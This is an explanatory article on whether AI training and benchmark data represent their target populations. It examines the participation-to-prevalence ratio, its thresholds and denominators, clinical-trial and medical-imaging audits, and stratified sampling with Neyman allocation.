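# Representativeness of Training and Benchmark Data for AI Systems, and Whether Proportional Balance Is Enough

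## What does it mean for a dataset to represent a population?

Representativeness is the relation between a dataset and the larger population it stands for. People who build or assess artificial intelligence (AI) systems often judge it by demographic shares: if women make up half of the people with a disease, they should supply about half of the records. Medical researchers measure this match with the participation-to-prevalence ratio (PPR), a subgroup's share of the dataset divided by its share of a chosen reference population. A ratio of 1 means that the shares are equal. Statisticians have argued since the 1890s about what a sample must have in common with a population before anyone may generalise from it. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace that history and conclude that the word "representative" nearly always needs qualification.

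### The data and the target population

A machine-learning model is a program that finds patterns in a set of examples, called training data, and applies them to new cases. Developers test the model on benchmark data, a separate set of examples with known answers. If the training data include few older women, the model may predict badly for them, and it may still score well if the benchmark also includes few older women. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) gives the example of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used in a well-known competition. Researchers assumed that good results on ImageNet would carry over to other image-recognition tasks, but Torralba and Efros found in 2011 that such assumptions did not reliably hold.

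The target population consists of the people or cases on which someone will use the system, or to which a result should apply. It often differs from the population the researchers sampled. For example, a hospital may train a model only on its own patients' records but hope to sell it to every hospital in the country. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite a review of the US patient cohorts used to develop clinical AI models, which found that 71% of the studies used cohorts from California, Massachusetts or New York, and that 34 states contributed none.

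Survey researchers go from a population to a dataset in several steps, and *Representativeness and Response Quality of Survey Data* (Cornesse, 2017) sets out the error that each step can add. Researchers first need a sampling frame, a list from which to draw the sample. In *Uncertainties in Statistical Data and Their Relation to the Design and Management* (1961), the statistician W. Edwards Deming imagined a study of typewriters in business with a frame that omits small establishments. He argued that judging whether such a gap ruins the study requires knowledge of the subject, not statistical theory. Researchers then draw the sample, which introduces chance error, and some of those selected refuse to take part.

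Collecting more records can make a dataset less representative if some groups refuse to take part more often than others. *Indicators for the representativeness of survey response* (Schouten, Cobben and Bethlehem, 2009) describes a 1998 Dutch household survey in which a second month of interviewing raised the response rate from 47.2% to 59.7%. In the full sample, 15.0% of people had at least one parent born abroad. Among respondents, the figure was 12.9% after one month and 12.5% after two, so the additional records made the data slightly less like the sample in this respect.

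We can check whether a dataset represents its target population only after someone has specified that population in writing. The survey statistician Leslie Kish, quoted in *Sampling and weighting of the Austrian Psychiatric Prevalence Survey (APPS)*, said the definition should state the population's content, units, extent and time. For example, it could be "adults with chest pain, counted by hospital visit, in Denmark, in 2026" rather than just "patients".

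### Competing meanings of "representative"

Kruskal and Mosteller's series of four papers from 1979 and 1980 is the standard inventory of how "representative" is used. It begins with *Representative sampling* (1979), a survey of non-scientific writing. Schouten and colleagues count nine interpretations in the series. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard applied six of them to AI and added two, one for synthetic data that imitate real data and one for papers that don't mention representativeness. Some writers use the word only as praise. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard found that ten of 108 papers introducing datasets at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021 asserted representativeness without justifying it. Four meanings are specific enough to matter for a dataset's composition.

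A representative sample can mean a miniature of the population, with every relevant group in its true proportion. Anders Kiær, the Norwegian statistician who proposed sampling to the International Statistical Institute in 1895, had this meaning in mind, and the PPR checks a simple version of it. A literal miniature is unattainable. Langer (2010), in *Probability Samples, Convenience Samples, and the Future of Survey Research*, reproduces a calculation that Gilbert, Light and Mosteller made in 1977 for a study of families. They took eight ordinary attributes, including marital status, sex, region, education and income, with two to six categories each. These combine into 57,600 types of person, and one record of each type might still be far too few. Chasalow and Levy add that nobody can check every possible variable, let alone every combination. In practice, a sample is therefore a miniature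 only with respect to a short list of variables that somebody chose.

Other statisticians apply the word "representative" to the sampling procedure rather than the sample. Jerzy Neyman argued in 1934 that one can define a representative *method* of sampling even if one cannot define a representative sample. Under the theory that grew from his work, the researcher selects units at random and knows each unit's probability of selection. These probabilities need not be equal, so a representative method can produce a lopsided sample by design. It can also produce one by chance. In a simple random sample of 100 people from a population that is half female, the number of women falls below 40 or above 60 about 3.5% of the time. A subgroup that makes up 1% of the population has a 13% chance of being absent from a random sample of 200. Zhao (2020), in *Sample representation in the social sciences*,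 cites a large American survey of mental health whose core sample was 47.5% male, against 49.1% in the population. The researchers corrected the shares by weighting, although on a strict reading of Neyman the procedure alone should have justified their inference.

Coverage means variety rather than proportion. A strong version requires at least one record from every relevant part of the population, in any proportion. Makers of AI datasets invoke coverage more than any other meaning. It appeared in 61% of the NeurIPS papers that Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard examined and in 84% of 32 dataset papers from ICCV, a computer-vision conference, whereas the miniature sense appeared in 14% and 31%, respectively. Diversity is easy to claim, though, and these figures reflect what the papers claimed, not what the datasets contained.

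Finally, a sample may be good enough for a stated purpose. In *representative sample* (2014), the chemists' body IUPAC defines the term as a sample that adequately reflects "the properties of interest", and says the right design depends on the objective. Ten patients with a bad reaction to a drug are enough to refute the claim that the drug never causes it, whoever they are, but they don't show how common the reaction is.

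Purposes can also conflict. *Redefining Representativeness of a Sample in Causal Terms* (Sikorski, Gebharter and Osimani, 2025) describes a hypothetical cause whose effect grows stronger when two other factors are high, in a population where both are usually low. A sample that mirrors the population gives the right average effect but contains too few people with high values to show how the effect varies. Sampling evenly across the values of both factors shows the variation, but gives the wrong average unless the researcher also knows how common each value is in the population. Sikorski and colleagues decline to call either sample better in general.

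### Marginal and joint shares

A marginal share describes one attribute, such as the percentage of people who are women, while a joint share describes a combination, such as the percentage who are women aged 65 and over. A dataset can match a population on every marginal share and still differ badly on the joint ones, as in this invented case.

| | Target population | Dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Women under 65 | 40% | 50% |
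| Women 65 and over | 10% | 0% |
| Men under 65 | 40% | 30% |
| Men 65 and over | 10% | 20% |
| **All women** | **50%** | **50%** |
| **All people 65 and over** | **20%** | **20%** |

In this example, women and people aged 65 and over each have a participation-to-prevalence ratio (PPR) of 1, yet the dataset contains no older women. This is possible because there are too few marginal shares to determine the share of every combination of attributes. If half of the records come from women and a fifth from people aged 65 and over, older women can make up anywhere from 0% to 20% of the dataset. Each added attribute leaves more combinations undetermined, since ten yes-or-no attributes have ten marginal shares but 1,024 combinations.

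Checking the share of each combination of attributes is the obvious remedy, but the number of records in each combination shrinks quickly as attributes are added. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard describe an attempt to balance ImageNet's demographics in which the developers could balance only one attribute at a time, because combinations such as race and gender left too few images in each category.

### Proportional balance, equal balance and coverage

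Suppose three subgroups make up 90%, 9% and 1% of a population, and a dataset can hold 1,000 records. Proportional balance gives the subgroups 900, 90 and 10 records, while equal balance gives each about 333. Coverage requires only that no relevant kind of case is missing, whatever the split.

Proportional balance suits questions about the population as a whole. The plain average over the records estimates the population average without correction, and a model trained to minimise average error is influenced by each subgroup in proportion to its size. Small subgroups therefore have little influence on the model, and a benchmark measures its performance on them imprecisely. If a model is right for 80% of the smallest subgroup, an estimate of that accuracy from 10 members has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of about 13 percentage points.

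With 333 members, the standard error falls to about 2 points. Researchers use equal balance so that they can describe and compare subgroups with similar precision. But the plain average over the records then no longer represents the real population, because the 1% subgroup makes up a third of the dataset.

Coverage aims instead to include in the data every kind of case that will arise when the system is used. The relevant differences between cases need not be demographic, and for a model that reads X-rays they may be the make of the scanner or the stage of the disease. Neither kind of balance guarantees coverage. The dataset in the table above has equal numbers of men and women, which matches their true proportion, but it still leaves out a tenth of the population. Covariate overlap is a related and more exact condition, which requires every combination of relevant characteristics in the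 target population to occur in the data.

### Validity and fair behaviour

Rudolph, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *What does it mean to be "representative"?*, define representativeness as a form of validity. A study is representative if its estimate generalises to the target population, whether through the sampling, through separate estimates for each stratum (a non-overlapping part of the population) or through later adjustment. Sikorski and colleagues consider this definition almost trivially right but of little help to someone who has not yet collected the data. Their own definition, which concerns causal effects, requires the sample and population to share the same causal structure and the same distribution of the other factors that could alter the effect, but allows them to differ in everything else. For example, the sample needs to match the population on sex only if sex, or something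 associated with it, changes the result.

A model behaves fairly when it makes errors at similar rates across subgroups. One example illustrates most of the usual measures. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a model correctly flags 80 of those 100 and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 healthy patients.

- Accuracy is the share of all cases that the model classifies correctly. Here it is 80 sick and 810 healthy patients out of 1,000, or 89%. A model that flagged nobody would reach 90%, so accuracy alone is a poor guide when a disease is rare.
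- The true positive rate is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%.
- AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies to models that output a score. It is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. If two sick patients score 0.9 and 0.4 and two healthy ones 0.6 and 0.2, the sick patient scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5.
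- The equal-opportunity gap is the difference between two subgroups' true positive rates. If the 100 sick patients are 80 men, of whom the model flags 68, and 20 women, of whom it flags 12, the rates are 85% and 60% and the gap is 25 percentage points.

The example also shows that validity and fairness are separate. On a benchmark with four sick men for every sick woman, as in the target population, the model's true positive rate is 80%. That is correct for the population, but the model still misses 40% of the sick women. On a benchmark with equal numbers of sick men and sick women, the rate is 72.5%, which is wrong for the population as a whole. The gap between the sexes is 25 points on both benchmarks.

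Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard tested how the composition of training data bears on both aims by predicting the logarithm of people's income from nine characteristics in US census data for California. They trained one model on all 156,532 training records and others on samples a fifth that size. A miniature sample kept the true share of each of 54 combinations of age band, sex and race, while a coverage sample favoured people with unusual characteristics. The miniature did almost exactly as well as the full data, with a mean squared error (the average squared distance between prediction and truth) of 0.7915 against 0.7912. The coverage sample did about 5% worse, at 0.8321.

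The order reversed on fairness. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard compared White people, who made up 62.2% of the Californian records, with Native Americans, who made up 0.9%. Their index of disparity in predicted income was 0.240 for the miniature, 0.229 for the full data and 0.164 for the coverage sample. The coverage sample also did better on a second index, which takes account of actual income. When they applied the Californian models to the other 49 states and Puerto Rico, the coverage model had the smaller error in 41 of the 50 places.

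The miniature in this experiment matched joint shares, a stricter standard than a PPR of 1 for each attribute, and it reproduced the results of the full data, including the disparity. This is some evidence that proportional representation serves the average but not the smallest subgroup. However, the evidence comes from a simple linear model and one pair of subgroups. The coverage sample also differed from the miniature in working hours as well as race, so racial shares alone may not explain the smaller disparity. A smaller disparity in predicted income also does not prove that the predictions for Native Americans became more accurate. It therefore remains open whether matching the proportions of the target population ensures either a valid result or fair behaviour.

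## How is the participation-to-prevalence ratio calculated, and what do its thresholds show?

The participation-to-prevalence ratio (PPR) grew out of efforts to check whether drug companies tested new products on enough women. In 2001, two US government reviews examined women's participation in trials of new drugs, one by officials at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) (Evelyn, Toigo and colleagues, 2001) and the other by the GAO, the congressional audit office. The GAO found that women made up 52% of participants from 1998 to 2000. But it found relatively few women in the small early studies that establish safe doses, and it doubted that companies and FDA reviewers fully used the data they had on women.

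Whether 52% is the right share of women in a trial depends on what share of people with the disease are women. It would be too low for osteoporosis, which mostly affects women, and too high for a disease that mostly affects men. In *Participation of women and sex analyses in late-phase clinical trials*, Poon and colleagues (2013) therefore divided women's share of participants by their share of people with the disease. They did this for 61 products that the FDA approved from 2007 to 2009, leaving out those for children or for one sex only. The ratio was at least 0.80 for 64% of the 50 conventional drugs and 91% of the 11 biologics (medicines made from living cells or organisms).

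### The formula and its thresholds

Suppose that g of the n records in a dataset come from a subgroup, and that G of the N people in the reference population belong to it. Then:

PPR = (g / n) ÷ (G / N)

Khan, Khan and colleagues (2020), in *Participation of Women and Older Participants in Randomized Clinical Trials*, give the example of a disease in which 60% of patients are women. If women make up 40% of trial participants, the PPR is 40/60, or about 0.67.

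The denominator of the PPR is a group's share of everyone who has a disease. The name can mislead because "prevalence" usually means the proportion of the group that has the disease. Converting one into the other requires the size of each group. For example, suppose a disease affects 10% of a minority that makes up 20% of the population, and 5% of everyone else. The minority then accounts for 2 of every 6 patients, so the denominator is 33%, not 10%.

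Auditors usually call a group under-represented if its PPR is below 0.8, adequately represented from 0.8 to 1.2, and over-represented above 1.2. These cut-offs have little justification. *Reporting of Study Participant Demographic Characteristics and Demographic Representation* (Varma, Wallach and colleagues, 2021) credits them to Poon and colleagues, whose summary of their own results uses only the lower one. Khan and colleagues adopted them because earlier studies had. *Participation of Women in Cardiovascular Trials From 2017 to 2023* (Rivera, Magalong and colleagues, 2025) justifies the 0.8 to 1.2 range as a pragmatic margin of about 20% that allows for sampling variability and demographic fluctuations. But sampling variability depends on the size of the dataset and of the group, so no single margin can allow for it in every case.

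The band also has no demonstrated link to trial results. *Representation of women in clinical trials*, an audit of trials behind FDA-approved cancer drugs, compared trials with and without adequate female enrolment. The average hazard ratio (the rate of bad outcomes on the drug relative to the comparison treatment) was 0.616 in one set and 0.613 in the other. These figures cover all patients, so they don't rule out worse results for women, but they don't support 0.8 as the point at which a trial becomes unreliable.

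### What audits of clinical trials have found

Two audits from 2025 cover trials on heart disease and related conditions. Rivera and colleagues analysed 1,079 trials from a US registry. Women made up 41% of the almost 1.4 million participants. The median PPR for women was 0.59 in trials on atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), 0.66 in coronary heart disease and 0.74 in stroke, but 1.44 in obesity. In *Consideration of sex/gender aspects in cardiovascular clinical trials*, Bley, Mathez and colleagues (2025) examined 1,593 published trials and found a median of 0.77 overall and 0.57 in ischaemic heart disease, which is largely the same category as coronary heart disease.

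Both audits therefore found too few women in trials on narrowed heart arteries. They differ on atrial fibrillation, where Bley and colleagues' median was close to 0.8. The two teams used different trials, which may explain the gap, but they also used different denominators. For the US, Rivera and colleagues put women at 65% of people with atrial fibrillation or arrhythmia. A trial with 40% women has a PPR of 0.62 against that figure and 0.80 against an even split, so changing the reference data alone could move it into the band.

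Varma and colleagues calculated PPRs for race and age as well as sex, in studies of 45 cancer drugs that the FDA approved from 2012 to 2016. In the studies that companies ran before approval, the average PPR was 0.91 for women, 0.73 for people aged 65 and over, 0.95 for White patients and 0.32 for Black patients. Regulators often ask for further studies after approval, partly to fill such gaps, but the PPR for Black patients in those studies was even lower, at 0.21. Asian patients had a PPR of 3.99 before approval. The denominator was their share of US cancer patients, so any recruitment in Asia would raise their PPR without improving the representation of Asian Americans.

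### The choice of denominator

The same dataset can pass or fail depending on the reference population. Appelbaum, Virk and colleagues (2025), in *An Examination of Demographic Involvement in Minimally Invasive Glaucoma Surgery*, estimated from US insurance claims that 22.9% of people with the most common form of glaucoma are Black. Rho's *Trends in Clinical Trial Participation of Approved Drugs by Sex and Race* puts the Black share of the US population at 13%. If 15% of the records in a glaucoma dataset came from Black patients, the PPR would be 15/22.9, or 0.66, relative to people with the disease, but 15/13, or 1.15, relative to all US residents. An auditor would report under-representation in the first case and adequate representation in the second.

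The right denominator depends on the target population. A model that helps surgeons choose an operation for glaucoma will be used on glaucoma patients, so 22.9% is the better figure. A model that screens all adults for glaucoma will be used mostly on healthy people, so the general population is a closer match. Census shares can also be useful for studying recruitment. *Are older adult research participants representative of the general population?* compares 3,671 volunteers in 19 studies at one research centre with census figures, including figures weighted by postcode. That comparison can show which residents the centre fails to reach, but not whether the participants in a study of a particular disease match the patients who have it.

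Auditors often use whatever figures exist. Researchers at the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development found disease-specific figures for only 57% of the drug approvals they studied, according to Clinical Researcher (2020). For the other 43%, they used US census figures, assuming that the disease was equally common in every group. If Black people are more likely to have the disease, this assumption makes the denominator too small and overstates their representation in the trial.

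Geography can also distort the ratio. Appelbaum and colleagues applied their US denominator to every trial, including one at a single hospital in Oceania with no Black participants. The resulting ratio of 0 compares that hospital's patients with Americans. *Twenty years of participation of racialised groups in type 2 diabetes* (Ahmed, de Souza and colleagues, 2024) uses worldwide shares of 11.7% white and 88.3% "racialised" for trials that recruited in three or more regions without reporting how many people came from each. "Racialised" here means everyone whom the investigators did not describe as white. Against those shares, a trial with 80% white participants has a PPR of 6.8 for white people and 0.23 for racialised people. If the white share is really 20%, the highest the paper tested, the ratios become 4.0 and 0.25. The direction of the imbalance is the same under both assumptions, but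 the size of the white ratio depends heavily on which one is used.

Even a disease-specific figure for the right country counts only diagnosed people. Zaaijer and Groen (2026), in *Sex representation in trials relative to indication-specific disease burden in FDA-approved drugs*, point out that if the diagnostic criteria are based on men's symptoms, the recorded share of women will be too low. Suppose women are half of the people with a disease but only 40% of those diagnosed. A trial with 40% women then has a PPR of 1 when calculated from diagnosed patients, but the PPR would be 0.8 if everyone with the disease were counted.

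### Ceilings and asymmetry

No group can make up more than 100% of a dataset, so the PPR has a ceiling of 1 divided by the group's population share. The ceiling is 50 for a group that makes up 2% of the population, 2 for a group that makes up half, and 1.11 for a group that makes up 90%. Under the usual thresholds, the 90% group can never count as over-represented, even if the dataset contains nobody else.

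In Zaaijer and Groen's data, women make up 82% of people with osteoporosis, and both of the trials they examined for the disease enrolled only women. The PPR for women was 1.22, barely above the band, while the PPR for men was 0.

By the same arithmetic, a shortfall in a small group barely changes the majority's ratio. If a minority that makes up 10% of the population supplies only 5% of the data, its PPR is 0.5, while the majority's rises from 1 to 1.06. In Varma and colleagues' audit, the ratio of 0.95 for White patients does not reveal the ratio of 0.32 for Black patients. An auditor therefore has to calculate the ratio for every group. Rivera and colleagues calculated it only for women, and describe the obesity trials as having proportional representation or over-representation of women. If women make up 51% of people with obesity, which is the paper's US figure, a PPR of 1.44 for women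 means a PPR of about 0.54 for men, well below the band.

The thresholds of 0.8 and 1.2 are also not equally far from 1 in proportional terms. Half the expected share (0.5) and twice the expected share (2) are equal departures on that scale, so the counterpart of 0.8 is 1.25. Drug regulators use the range 0.8 to 1.25 to judge whether two versions of a drug produce the same exposure in the body. *Sex Proportionality in Pre-clinical and Clinical Trials*, a review of 22 applications to the European Medicines Agency, uses the same range to compare drug exposure in women and men. The difference between 1.2 and 1.25 rarely matters in practice, but it is another sign that the PPR band is a matter of convenience.

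### How far chance alone moves the ratio

A random sample seldom has a PPR of exactly 1. If a subgroup's true share is p, its share of a random sample of n records has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the standard error of the PPR:

standard error = √((1 − p) / (n × p))

The error grows as the group gets smaller. In a random sample of 500, we expect a 2% group to supply ten records. Its PPR is within the band only if it supplies between 8 and 12, and it misses that range about two times in five even though the sampling is fair.

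To keep the PPR within 0.2 of 1 in 95% of random samples, 1.96 standard errors must equal 0.2, so the whole dataset needs n ≈ 96 × (1 − p)/p records, where p is the group's share of the population. That is about 96 records for a group that makes up half of the population, 860 for a 10% group, and 4,700 for a 2% group. The 20% margin is therefore a reasonable allowance for chance when an auditor counts women in a trial of a hundred people, but it is far too strict for small minorities in a trial of that size. It is also too lenient for large datasets. In a random sample of 50,000, the PPR of a 50% group would almost never differ from 1 by more than 0.02.

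Some published findings about representation rest on small numbers of participants. Appelbaum and colleagues report that universities and medical centres over-represented Black patients in their glaucoma and cataract trials, with a PPR of 1.25. Those trials had 38 Black participants out of 132, and a PPR of 1 would have required 30. A random sample would differ from 30 by that much, in either direction, more than one time in ten.

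The confidence intervals that Varma and colleagues calculated are too narrow for small groups. In the pre-approval melanoma studies, two of 662 participants were Black, where the US patient population would imply about three. They report a PPR of 0.63 with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 0.63. An exact calculation gives an interval from about 0.08 to 2.3, which includes both severe under-representation and severe over-representation. They appear to have applied the uncertainty in the trial's percentage directly to the ratio, without first dividing it by the population's percentage (0.48%). The very low ratios for Black patients in common cancers don't depend on this mistake. In multiple myeloma, for example, 164 of 2,573 participants were Black, while an exact match to the patient population would have been about 527.

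Zaaijer and Groen replaced the fixed band with a chi-squared test, which checks whether a gap is larger than chance would readily produce. In 43.5% of 191 groups of trial participants, women's share did not differ significantly from their share of patients. It was too high in 23% and too low in 33.5%. The test has the opposite weakness to a fixed band, because its result depends on the size of the trial as well as the size of the gap. If half of the patients are women, a trial with 6 women among 20 participants passes at the usual 5% level with a PPR of 0.6, while a trial with 4,800 women among 10,000 fails with a PPR of 0.96. A correctly calculated confidence interval around the PPR avoids both problems by showing how large the gap is and how precisely it is measured. However, trial participants are volunteers rather than random draws, so the interval covers only the uncertainty that comes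 from chance.

### Pooled, missing and combined data

An average across trials can hide large imbalances in opposite directions. If two trials of equal size study diseases that affect men and women equally, and one has 30% women and the other 70%, the pooled PPR is 1, although the individual ratios are 0.6 and 1.4. In cancer research, *Representation of women in clinical trials* reports a weighted average PPR of 0.91, which is inside the band, yet women were below their share of patients in 66.9% of the trials. The ratio was 0.63 in stomach cancer and 0.71 in liver cancer. Varma and colleagues also found 0.91 for women overall, but 0.64 in thyroid cancer, which is the relevant figure for anyone using the thyroid cancer evidence.

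Missing demographic data can change the ratio as much as real imbalance does. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 records, of which 100 come from people recorded as Black and 200 have no recorded race, and Black people make up 13% of the reference population. If the auditor drops the 200 records, the PPR is 0.96. If none of the 200 people are Black, it is 0.77, and if all of them are, it is 2.3. Appelbaum and colleagues found race data in only 14 of their 21 trials. For trials run by device companies, they give the share of Black participants as both 9.4% and 7.5%. The first figure covers the trials that reported race, and the second appears to divide the same number of Black participants by the total number of participants. The PPR is 0.41 with the first figure and 0.33 with the second.

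Combinations of attributes, such as older women, are even harder to assess because the groups are smaller, so chance affects their ratios more. If two independent attributes each occur in 10% of the population, 1% of people have both, and a random sample needs about 9,500 records to keep that group's ratio reliably within the band. Reference figures for combinations are also harder to find than figures for single attributes.

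### Representation ratios in audits of AI data

Researchers have begun to apply the same calculation to the data behind medical AI. In *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness*, Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues (2025) audited 249 competitions held from 2018 to 2023, which covered 458 tasks such as outlining a tumour on a scan. Later researchers often reuse the competition data as benchmarks. Relative to world population, the tasks over-represented North America (a ratio of 15.9) and Europe (7.9) and under-represented Asia (0.5), South America (0.2) and Africa (0.1).

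These numbers resemble PPRs, but they count tasks rather than patients. A task with 17 training images counts as much as one with 20,000. A task with data from several continents counts once for each, so the continents' shares can add up to more than 100%. In a true PPR, every record belongs to exactly one group, so the population-weighted average of the ratios is 1 and one group can be over-represented only if another is under-represented. That constraint doesn't hold here. The scarcity of African data is too extreme for the counting method to explain, but the 15.9 for North America measures over-representation among tasks, not patients.

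Reinke and colleagues also calculated ratios for types of scan, which may matter as much to a model as demographic groups do. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) was over-represented, with a ratio of 4.4, and ultrasound was under-represented, with a ratio of 0.16. The reference was the mix of MRI, CT and ultrasound scans among older adults in the United States in 2016, so the ratios would differ for a hospital in a country with few MRI machines. They mostly could not audit sex and age, the usual subjects of a PPR, because only 30% of the tasks came with the sex distribution of the patients and only 5% with a sufficiently detailed age distribution.

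In *A Generative Approach for Semantic Auditing of Electronic Health Records*, Girshovitz, Ambus and colleagues (2025) automated the comparison. Their program uses a large language model to search for published figures, such as the percentage of diabetes patients who also have high blood pressure, and to write a test for each one. A dataset passes a test if the observed share divided by the expected share is between 0.85 and 1.15. For continuous characteristics such as age, the program also calculates a standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual values, and flags results of 0.2 or more. When Girshovitz and colleagues varied both cut-offs, changing the margin for the ratio affected the failure rate much more than changing the cut-off for the standardised difference.

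The program correctly detected that All of Us, a large US research collection, contains more women and more people from minority groups than the general population, a known result of how the project recruits. But between 90% and 97% of tests failed across four sets of patients, and many failures were unrelated to representation. In one collection of intensive-care records, the diagnosis codes lacked decimal points, so the program found almost none of the patients it was looking for. The expected values were also unreliable. Between 35% and 93% of them were valid, depending on the set. Intensive-care patients also differ from the public, so a failed test is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove a fault.

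### Other measures of the match

Some alternative measures restate the PPR. The Tufts researchers' "disparity percentage" is the actual number of participants minus the expected number, divided by the expected number, which equals the PPR minus 1. A PPR of 0.66 is therefore a disparity of −34%. The difference in percentage points instead shows how much of the whole dataset would have to change.

Unlike the PPR, an odds ratio has no ceiling. It divides the odds that a record in the dataset belongs to the group (the group's share divided by everyone else's) by the same odds in the population. For a 10% minority that supplies 5% of the data, the odds ratio is 0.47, and for the majority it is the inverse, 2.11. The two odds ratios therefore always show the same degree of imbalance, whereas the corresponding PPRs, 0.5 and 1.06, do not. However, odds are harder to interpret than shares.

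Other measures summarise all categories of an attribute in one number. Whitney, Baughan and colleagues (2023), in *Longitudinal assessment of demographic representativeness*, used the Jensen-Shannon distance to track the representativeness of MIDRC, a US collection of medical images for developing AI, as it grew to more than 55,000 patients. To calculate the distance, we first average each category's share of the dataset and its share of the population. We then divide each category's share of the dataset by that average, take the base-2 logarithm, multiply it by the category's share of the dataset, and add up the results. This total measures how far the dataset's shares are from the averages. We calculate the same total for the population. The distance is the square root of the mean of the two totals. It is 0 if the two sets of shares are identical and 1 if they have no category in common.

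The table compares these measures for four invented cases, each with one group and everyone else. It uses the version of the standardised difference for shares, which divides the gap by the typical spread of a yes-or-no characteristic.

| Group's share of population → dataset | Group's PPR | PPR of everyone else | Difference (points) | Standardised difference | Jensen-Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
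| 50% → 40% | 0.80 | 1.20 | −10 | 0.20 | 0.085 |
| 10% → 5% | 0.50 | 1.06 | −5 | 0.19 | 0.081 |
| 2% → 1% | 0.50 | 1.01 | −1 | 0.08 | 0.035 |
| 2% → 0% | 0.00 | 1.02 | −2 | 0.20 | 0.100 |

The standardised difference and the Jensen-Shannon distance give little weight to small groups. Both change little when a 2% group is halved, and both give about the same value when that group disappears completely as when a group that makes up half of the population is modestly underrepresented. The Jensen-Shannon distance also depends on how missing groups are handled. Whitney and colleagues state that they added up only the categories present in both populations they compared. Taken literally, this rule drops a missing group from the sum, which lowers the distance in the last row from 0.100 to about 0.009.

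The Jensen-Shannon distance also doesn't show whether a group is overrepresented or underrepresented. For example, MIDRC contained a higher proportion of Black patients than the US population, but the distance alone would not reveal that the proportion was higher rather than lower. Missing data also affect the distance. The public health records used as the reference for COVID-19 cases lacked ethnicity for over 40% of people, and Whitney and colleagues attribute much of the measured distance on ethnicity to that gap. They recommend using the distance for a whole attribute and the PPR for individual subgroups. They also call for research on how different PPR ranges affect the adequacy of representation, so that criteria can become more specific.

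### The meaning of a ratio of 1

A PPR of 1 shows only that a group's share of the data matches its share of one reference population, according to one set of figures. It doesn't show how many records the group has. A group that makes up 2% of the reference population has a PPR of 1 with one person in a dataset of 50 or 1,000 people in a dataset of 50,000. The ratio also doesn't show which members of the group are in the data. A trial can enrol women in proportion to their share of patients and still include only women who are healthier than most female patients.

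The ratio also doesn't show whether anyone has looked at the subgroup's results. Only 53% of the cholesterol trials in Khan and colleagues' audit reported outcomes by sex, and *Representation of women in clinical trials* found safety data by sex in 4% of cancer trials. Zaaijer and Groen illustrate the risk with zolpidem, a sleeping drug. About two decades after approving it, the FDA lowered the recommended dose for women because they stay impaired for longer the next morning and are at greater risk when driving. The difference became clear only after researchers analysed the data by sex.

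## What can stratified sampling and reweighting correct?

Researchers have two standard remedies for a dataset with the wrong mix of groups. Stratified sampling controls how many records they draw from each group, and reweighting makes some records count more than others after collection. Both methods correct the proportions between groups, but they do not correct for how people within a group came to be in the data.

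### How stratified sampling works

Suppose a hospital network wants to know how often a diagnostic model is right for its patients, 90% of whom belong to one group and 10% to another. In a simple random sample of 1,000 patients, the smaller group's share would vary by chance. Stratified sampling removes this variation in three steps:

1. The researchers divide the whole population into strata and find out what share of it each stratum contains.
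2. They draw a separate random sample of a fixed size from each stratum.
3. They calculate the average in each stratum and combine these averages in proportion to the population shares.

If stratum h contains a share W_h of the population and the average of its sample is ȳ_h, then:

estimate = Σ W_h × ȳ_h

Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, gave the variance of such an estimate. When each sample is a small part of its stratum, it simplifies to:

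variance = Σ W_h² × S_h² / n_h

Here n_h is the number of records from the stratum and S_h is the standard deviation of individual values within it. For a yes-or-no outcome such as "the model was right", S_h is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

Only differences within strata appear in this formula, so stratification helps most when the people in each stratum are alike. Demographic strata often help little. If the model is right for 95% of the larger group and 80% of the smaller one, a simple random sample of 1,000 records estimates overall accuracy with a margin of error of 1.53 percentage points. A stratified sample with 900 and 100 records reduces that only to 1.50, because most of the variation lies within the groups, where the model is right for some members and wrong for others.

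The formula also treats every record as a separate random draw. Medical datasets often contain all the records from a few hospitals, and patients at the same hospital tend to resemble each other. Neyman discussed the same problem with census districts. He advised drawing a 15% sample of a population as 3,000 small units rather than 30 large ones, whatever the strata.

### Proportional, equal and Neyman allocation

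Arthur Bowley, the British statistician whose work Neyman built on, had considered only samples in proportion to the size of each stratum. Neyman dropped that restriction. The third step uses the true population shares, so the estimate is right on average whatever the sample sizes, as long as every stratum supplies some records. Researchers can then choose the sizes that give the smallest variance for a total of n records:

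n_h = n × (W_h × S_h) / Σ (W_k × S_k)

Under this rule, now known as Neyman allocation, a stratum supplies more records if it is larger or if its members vary more. In the example, the product of share and standard deviation is 0.9 × 0.218 = 0.196 for the larger group and 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 for the smaller one. The smaller group therefore supplies 0.04/(0.196 + 0.04) of the sample, or about 170 records. The table compares the 95% margins of error, in percentage points.

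| Allocation | Records (larger / smaller group) | Larger group | Smaller group | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 900 / 100 | 1.4 | 7.8 | 1.50 |
| Equal | 500 / 500 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 1.75 |
| Neyman | 831 / 169 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 1.46 |

Neyman allocation gives the most precise overall figure, but its margin of error is only 0.04 points smaller than that of proportional allocation. Equal allocation more than halves the smaller group's margin and widens the overall margin by a quarter of a point. That is a small loss of overall precision for anyone who wants to know how the model performs on the smaller group, although comparing groups has its own requirements for test set size.

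Neyman allocation is designed to estimate the overall average, so it can leave small groups with too few records for precise estimates of their own. If the smaller group made up 1% of patients rather than 10%, it would supply about 18 of the 1,000 records, and the margin of error for accuracy on that group would be about 18 percentage points.

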